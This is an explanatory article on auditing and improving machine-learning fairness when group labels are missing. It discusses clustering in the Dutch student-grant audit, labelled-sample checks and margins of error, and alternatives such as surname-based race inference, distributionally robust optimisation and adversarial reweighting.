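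The cluster with the most flags also had the highest share of the affected group, but the match was loose. The percentages imply that about 41,000 of the 214,599 students had a non-European background, and that about 14,400 of them were in cluster 3. Cluster precision was therefore 41% and recall about 35%. About 20,700 students in cluster 3 were outside the affected group, while about half of the affected group was in cluster 2, where the flag rate was close to the average. Balancing the cluster sizes would raise the affected group's share of the data only from about 19% to 23%.

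The gap between clusters is also a poor measure of the gap between the groups. The flag rates in clusters 1 and 3 differ by 47 percentage points, but if the algorithm had flagged students of both backgrounds equally often within each cluster, it would have flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a gap of 10 points. The true gap could be larger, because students with a non-European background may also have had riskier profiles than others in their cluster.

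The clustering used the same three characteristics as DUO's algorithm, so clusters of vocational students living near their parents were bound to have high scores. DUO could have seen this in its own scoring table. The clusters also could not show who was at a disadvantage. Cluster 3 had unusually many students aged 15 to 18 and 25 to 50, so an auditor might have suspected discrimination by age or social class on the same evidence.

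Only outside statistics connected the clusters to migration background. DUO had no record of each student's origin, so Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance. Students with the same combination always fall in the same cluster. The researchers averaged these shares to get the 10%, 17% and 41%. An auditor with such statistics could estimate the gap between the groups almost directly from DUO's scoring rules, without any clusters. Clustering is more useful earlier, when it can give an auditor a reason to request the statistics. Holstege and colleagues call it a starting point for human experts and say it cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself.

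In the US, one source of outside statistics may disappear. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a July 2026 vote to propose ending the requirement that employers report staff demographics. New York's audit law uses the categories from these reports.

### Disadvantaged groups that no law names

The 20,700 students in cluster 3 without a non-European background are also the best argument for looking beyond legal categories. DUO flagged half the students in this cluster, mainly because of what they studied and how near their parents lived. Clustering can bring these 20,700 students to light, while an audit that compared only migration backgrounds would count them among the students who were better off.

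Legal categories can also be wrong for finding a technical fault. *Gender Shades* compared skin types because people of the same race can look very different, and a camera or a face model responds to appearance. Wang and colleagues give the example of dialect, which may matter more than race to whether a filter wrongly flags harmless text as abuse. They add that a legal audit may still have to examine the protected attributes.

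Standard audits can also miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a model approves 70% of majority women, 50% of majority men, 50% of minority women and 70% of minority men, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men both have an approval rate of 60%, and so do the majority and the minority. Separate audits by sex and by ethnicity would find no disparity, although minority women are 20 points behind majority women. New York's law requires a check of this combination. But eight grounds with only two values each give 256 combinations, and most of those groups are too small to test. Clustering could suggest which ones to examine, if the features separate them.

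Some researchers go further and drop the named groups altogether. They take their aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Wang and colleagues express the idea as a model $f_\theta$ that makes the average benefit $U$ as equal as possible across $k$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_k$, which the developer can define without protected attributes:

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{Var}_{s=1,\dots,k}\big[U(G_s;f_\theta)\big].$$

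This formula does not capture Rawls's idea well. If two groups have benefits of 60 and 80, reducing the second to 60 brings the variance to zero without helping anyone (levelling down). Maximizing the lowest benefit, much as group DRO minimizes the highest loss, is closer to his principle. Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to both versions. The group with the worst results may consist mostly of misclassified records and outliers, so improving its results may do nothing for a disadvantaged community. The cluster of misclassified benign skin lesions is one such group.

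People in a group the law doesn't name may still have some legal protection in Europe, because some equality provisions have no closed list of grounds. Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that everyone is equal before the law, and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list of grounds with "other status". But the European Court of Human Rights usually looks for an identifiable characteristic behind that status. A student might be able to argue that DUO disadvantaged people in vocational education. Membership of "cluster 3" would be much harder to defend as a status, especially since the same method found only two clusters in the 2019 data.

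## How can the result be checked, and what else can be done?

A developer with no group labels cannot tell whether balancing clusters has made a model fairer. Suppose a lender tests two models on 100 women and 100 men without knowing anyone's gender. The ordinary model approves 60 of the men and 50 of the women. The model trained on balanced clusters approves the same 110 people and ten more. The lender's records are identical whether those ten are women, which would cut the demographic parity gap from 10 percentage points to zero, or men, which would double it to 20.

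Any score the lender computes from those files is also identical, so the lender cannot use it to choose the features, the number of clusters or the final model for fairness. Researchers who made such choices well had the group labels. In the study of student behaviour, they used recorded attributes to pick the best oversampling method, and Zhang and Chunara used the true groups to find the best wording for CLIP.

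### Checking with a small labelled sample

The lender can check the result without knowing every applicant's sex or ethnicity. It can ask a random sample of applicants to volunteer this information, or have an outside body link the lender's records to labels that body already holds.

1. Keep the labelled people out of the clustering, the oversampling and the training. Afterwards, place each of them in the cluster with the nearest centre, as Holstege and colleagues did with students outside their training data.
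2. Measure cluster precision and recall.
3. Measure the gaps between the real groups for an ordinary model, a model trained on balanced classes without clusters, and the model trained on balanced clusters. Record each group's own rates as well, since levelling down also narrows a gap.
4. Repeat with other random seeds, numbers of clusters and sets of features, and report the whole spread of results.
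5. Repeat with random pseudo-groups of the same sizes as the clusters.

Precision is hard to judge without knowing how common the group is. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, offers a way to put groups of different sizes on one scale. Sharma, who works at a lending company, wants to find features that reveal protected groups, but the same calculation works for clusters. It divides the odds of belonging to the group inside the cluster by the odds in the whole population:

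$$B=\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population. A precision of 95% means a $B$ of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%. In the Dutch student grant audit, 41% of the most-flagged cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 19% of all students, so $B$ was only about 3.

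Step 4 matters because small samples give erratic gaps. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports tests of models that predict people's occupations. With 10,000 or 20,000 training records, the gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons reversed direction in some samples. With the smallest training sets, the models predicted only 41 surgeons in the test data.

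For step 5, the lender shuffles the cluster numbers among the training records, separately for repayers and defaulters. Each random pseudo-group then has as many repayers and defaulters as the cluster it replaces, so oversampling adds the same number of records of each kind. With 19 shuffles, clusters that were no better than random groups would have a 1 in 20 chance of leaving a smaller gap than all 19 random versions. Without this step, the lender might credit the clusters with an improvement that came from balancing the classes.

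A lender that checks many clusters or settings will also find differences by luck. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holstege and colleagues found that their tool did not report differences that did not exist when they used this correction and formed and tested the clusters on different people. The lender should likewise use half of its labelled sample to choose a setting and the other half to report the gap.

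Volunteers may differ from people who decline. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) warns that people from groups that have experienced discrimination may be the least willing to answer. The lender can compare the two on the features it records, but it cannot rule out other differences.

### How many labels are enough?

The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is

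$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' approval rates and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of labelled people. With 200 people per group and rates near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 points. A measured gap of 8 points is then compatible with a true gap of 18 points, or with a gap of 2 points in the other direction.

Measuring the equal opportunity gap requires a larger sample because it includes only people whose true outcome is positive. The table assumes that 40% of each group would repay and that all the rates are near 50%.

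| Labelled people per group | Margin for the demographic parity gap | Margin for the equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 15.5 points |
| 800 | 4.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 4,800 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |

If a group makes up 5% of applicants, the lender has to label about 4,000 people at random to find 200 of its members.

The check can measure a change in the gap more precisely than the gap itself if both models score the same people. If the two models disagree about 10% of the people in each group, the margin of error for the change is about 6 points with 200 people per group. It would be about 14 points if each model scored a separate sample.

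*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposes labelling a subset of the data and reporting a confidence interval, so that nobody calls a model biased or unbiased without enough evidence. For example, a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to might be 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. A researcher would need a dataset 3.8 times as large as WinoBias, the largest then available, to call that system biased with 95% confidence.

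### What the alternatives require

A developer who has some labels, or can get them, has alternatives to clustering. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) gives guidance on approaches ranging from direct access to demographic data to methods that collect no new data. The table compares the main options for training or checking a model.

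| Approach | What it needs | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling pseudo-groups | Features | Balanced clusters |
| Classifier trained on partial labels | Group labels for some people who resemble the rest | A guessed group for everyone else, with a measurable error rate |
| Race inferred from name and address | Names, addresses and census tables | A probability of each race for each person |
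| Distributionally robust optimisation | A minimum group size | An upper limit on the average loss of every group at least that large |
| Adversarial reweighting | Groups that the features and outcomes reveal, and reliable outcomes | Often better predictions for the worst-off group, without a guarantee |
| Trusted third party | An organisation that holds the labels and can link them | Measured gaps between the real groups |

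### A classifier trained on partial labels

Unlike k-means, a classifier can learn which features predict a person's group by training on people whose group is known. The developer can also measure how often the classifier is wrong on people with known groups who were left out of training.

Kenfack and colleagues propose a method of this kind, called FairDSR. They label 20% of each dataset and train a neural network to predict everyone else's group. They repeat each prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treat it as uncertain if the results vary. They then train the final model with a fairness constraint that covers only the people whose group the network predicted with confidence. Their results also held with 5% of the people labelled.

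Even the simple version, which applies the constraint to every guess, cut the demographic parity gap on Adult from 17.1 points to 0.9, while KSMOTE widened it. The guesses were about 85% accurate in that dataset, and a developer whose features reveal less about group membership should expect a smaller benefit. Kenfack and colleagues also note from earlier research that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for measuring bias. The developer still has to check the final model on people whose group and outcome are both known.

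### Inferring race from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators and lenders often infer it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It multiplies the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname by the share of each racial group that lives in the applicant's area:

$$\Pr(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, area})\ \propto\ \Pr(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times\Pr(\text{area}\mid\text{race}).$$

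The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing each race's product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and the applicant's area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives products in the ratio 0.6 to 1.2, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6/1.8, or one third. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near one another.

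In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. They combined 1.85 million North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, with average car insurance premiums. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters.

| | Self-reported race | Expected from mislabelling alone | Inferred race |
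|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

The middle column follows from who is in each inferred group. About 22% of the people labelled Black were white, which lowers that group's average premium, and about 11% of the people labelled white were Black, which raises the white group's average. Together these errors would shrink the measured gap between Black and white voters by about a third.

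But the audit with inferred race overstated the gap, because the errors in inferring race were not random. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, and premiums also depend on the area. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with inferred race, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. Their data probably exaggerate the effect, because each voter's premium is the average for their postcode, age and gender. They conclude that auditors can use inferred race to decide where to look, but not to measure discrimination definitively.

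Both distortions can also affect an audit that compares clusters. Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of cluster. In the aligned example, where group B makes up 5% of one cluster and 80% of the other, the clusters' approval rates would be 59% and 44%, so the 20-point gap between groups would appear as a 15-point gap between clusters. The clusters in the Dutch audit probably exaggerated the gap instead, because they were based on the same characteristics as the risk score. Inferred race and insurance premiums are linked in a similar way, since both depend on address.

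### Protecting the worst-off group without labels

Two other methods need neither group labels nor clusters. Both are designed to improve predictions for whichever group has the worst ones, not to make groups equal.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Unlike group DRO, which needs a list of groups, it considers every reweighting of the population that is not too extreme and trains the model to do well on the worst one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. The average loss $R_k(f)$ of every group at least that large then satisfies

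$$R_k(f)\ \le\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],\qquad r=\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)^2 .$$

Here $P$ is the population, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the weights and 1. The limit holds because giving weight only to the members of one group is an allowed reweighting. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the square of the amount by which any other loss exceeds it.

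The limit can be too high to be useful. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of people and the smallest group is 20% of the population, so $r$ is 16. Putting all the weight on the misclassified people gives a $D$ of 9, which is allowed, so the formula only limits each group's error rate to 100%. Simple arithmetic gives the smallest group a better limit of 50%, since the model would be wrong for half of its members even if every error fell in that group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose for right-or-wrong losses, and expect it to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss.

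The researchers tested the method on autocomplete software. Crowd workers retyped tweets written in either African-American English or standard American English. With DRO, median satisfaction among those typing the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with the other tweets fell slightly. But the researchers call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. For a lender, that warning should also apply to oversampling pseudo-groups, which puts no comparable limit on any real group's loss.

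Adversarial reweighting replaces the fixed range of weights with a second model. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a "learner" to predict the outcome and an "adversary" to find the kinds of people for whom the learner does badly. The adversary uses each person's features and true outcome to compute a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which becomes a training weight:

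$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_j}.$$

If a quarter of the people score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the first group gets a weight of 4 and the rest get about 1.3. The learner then trains on the weighted data, and training alternates between the two models. A simple adversary cannot pick out scattered individuals, so the higher weights go to groups of people who have something in common.

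Lahoti and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones. On Adult, the worst group's AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881, and the smallest group's rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On COMPAS, the worst group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. They tuned the method for overall AUC without group labels, so a developer who lacks them could have done the same.

They attribute the difference partly to how well group membership can be predicted from the data. A simple model predicted race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 61% on COMPAS. But about 85% of the people in Adult are white, so always predicting "white" would be almost as accurate there. Their other explanation is more convincing. COMPAS has unreliable outcome labels, and neither adversarial reweighting nor DRO can distinguish a model's mistake from a wrong label. DRO did much worse on COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.572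 for the worst group.

In *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this weakness by averaging each person's weight with the weights of people who affect the model's training similarly. One mislabelled record then has less influence. They prefer this to clustering because it is hard to guarantee that clusters overlap much with the real groups.

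Improving predictions for the worst-off group does not necessarily narrow the gaps a regulator would measure. When Kenfack and colleagues tested DRO and adversarial reweighting on the Adult dataset, both left the demographic parity gap about as wide as before. Conversely, Lahoti and colleagues found that a method designed for equal opportunity narrowed the gaps in false positive rates but gave the worst-off groups in Adult and COMPAS a lower AUC than adversarial reweighting did.

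### Leaving the labels with a third party

A developer can also have the results checked for real demographic groups without seeing anyone's label. The lender sends a trusted third party an identifier, the decision and the outcome for each applicant. The third party matches these to the labels it holds and returns each group's rates. Statistics Netherlands did something similar in the Dutch audit, supplying group statistics but no individual labels.

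The third party has to limit the questions it answers, because a lender that could ask for the demographic make-up of 200 people and then of 199 of them could work out the group of the person it left out. The third party can refuse to report on small groups or add random noise to its answers, but noise widens the margin of error. Some researchers train models on encrypted labels, so that the developer can correct a gap as well as measure it.

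Such services may be hard to find. In June 2023, the UK government knew of no intermediary that offered one in the UK, and it thought direct collection would remain the best option for many organisations in the short term. People may be more willing to answer than developers expect. In the government's surveys, 65% of respondents were comfortable giving it demographic data to check whether services were fair, and 77% were unconcerned about sharing such data when applying for a job. Respondents were most reluctant to share it with big technology and social media companies.

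### Is clustering more private than inference?

Someone who leaves the ethnicity question blank may not want the lender to know the answer. A program that infers it overrides that choice, and the person may never find out. The UK government says that inferred attributes probably count as personal data, often of the specially protected kind, and that fixed categories can misrepresent people who don't identify with them. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue more broadly that fairness techniques largely ignore who governs the data and the oppression involved in categorising people. They reject the idea that enough data and clever methods can overcome discrimination.

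Clustering avoids some of these problems. The lender doesn't label anyone as Black or Muslim, and it can delete the cluster numbers after training. But the lender still processes people's records for a purpose they may not expect. The privacy benefit also shrinks as the clusters match ethnicity more closely.

Checking the clusters can reveal people's groups. If the lender learns that 80% of a cluster belongs to group B, it can guess the group of every member, including people who declined to answer. A third party can prevent this by reporting the gaps between the real groups but not the precision and recall figures.

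### When clustering is still reasonable

Clustering is useful for exploring data when nobody knows which groups to compare. Holstege and colleagues have released their audit tool as open-source software, with a web version for people who don't program. If a cluster has an unusually high error rate, the developer has reason to look for a cause, such as missing features or unreliable outcomes. The developer can fix some of these causes without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

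If a labelled sample is available, a developer could also use it to test cluster balancing against other methods. The same labels might be enough to train a classifier, so the developer should compare cluster balancing with that option.

Clusters can also help a lender choose whom to ask for labels. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them from group B, and its clusters have the proportions of the aligned example. A random sample of 400 people would include about 80 from group B. If the lender instead asked 200 people from each cluster, it would find about 170: 160 in the smaller cluster and 10 in the larger one. It would have to give those ten more weight, because they represent 400 people. After weighting, the 170 give about as much precision as 125 people drawn at random from group B, and the margin of error for the gap between the groups falls from about 12 points to 11. The lender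 could find members of group B with fewer requests by asking only people in the smaller cluster, but it would learn nothing about the members of group B whose features most resemble group A's.
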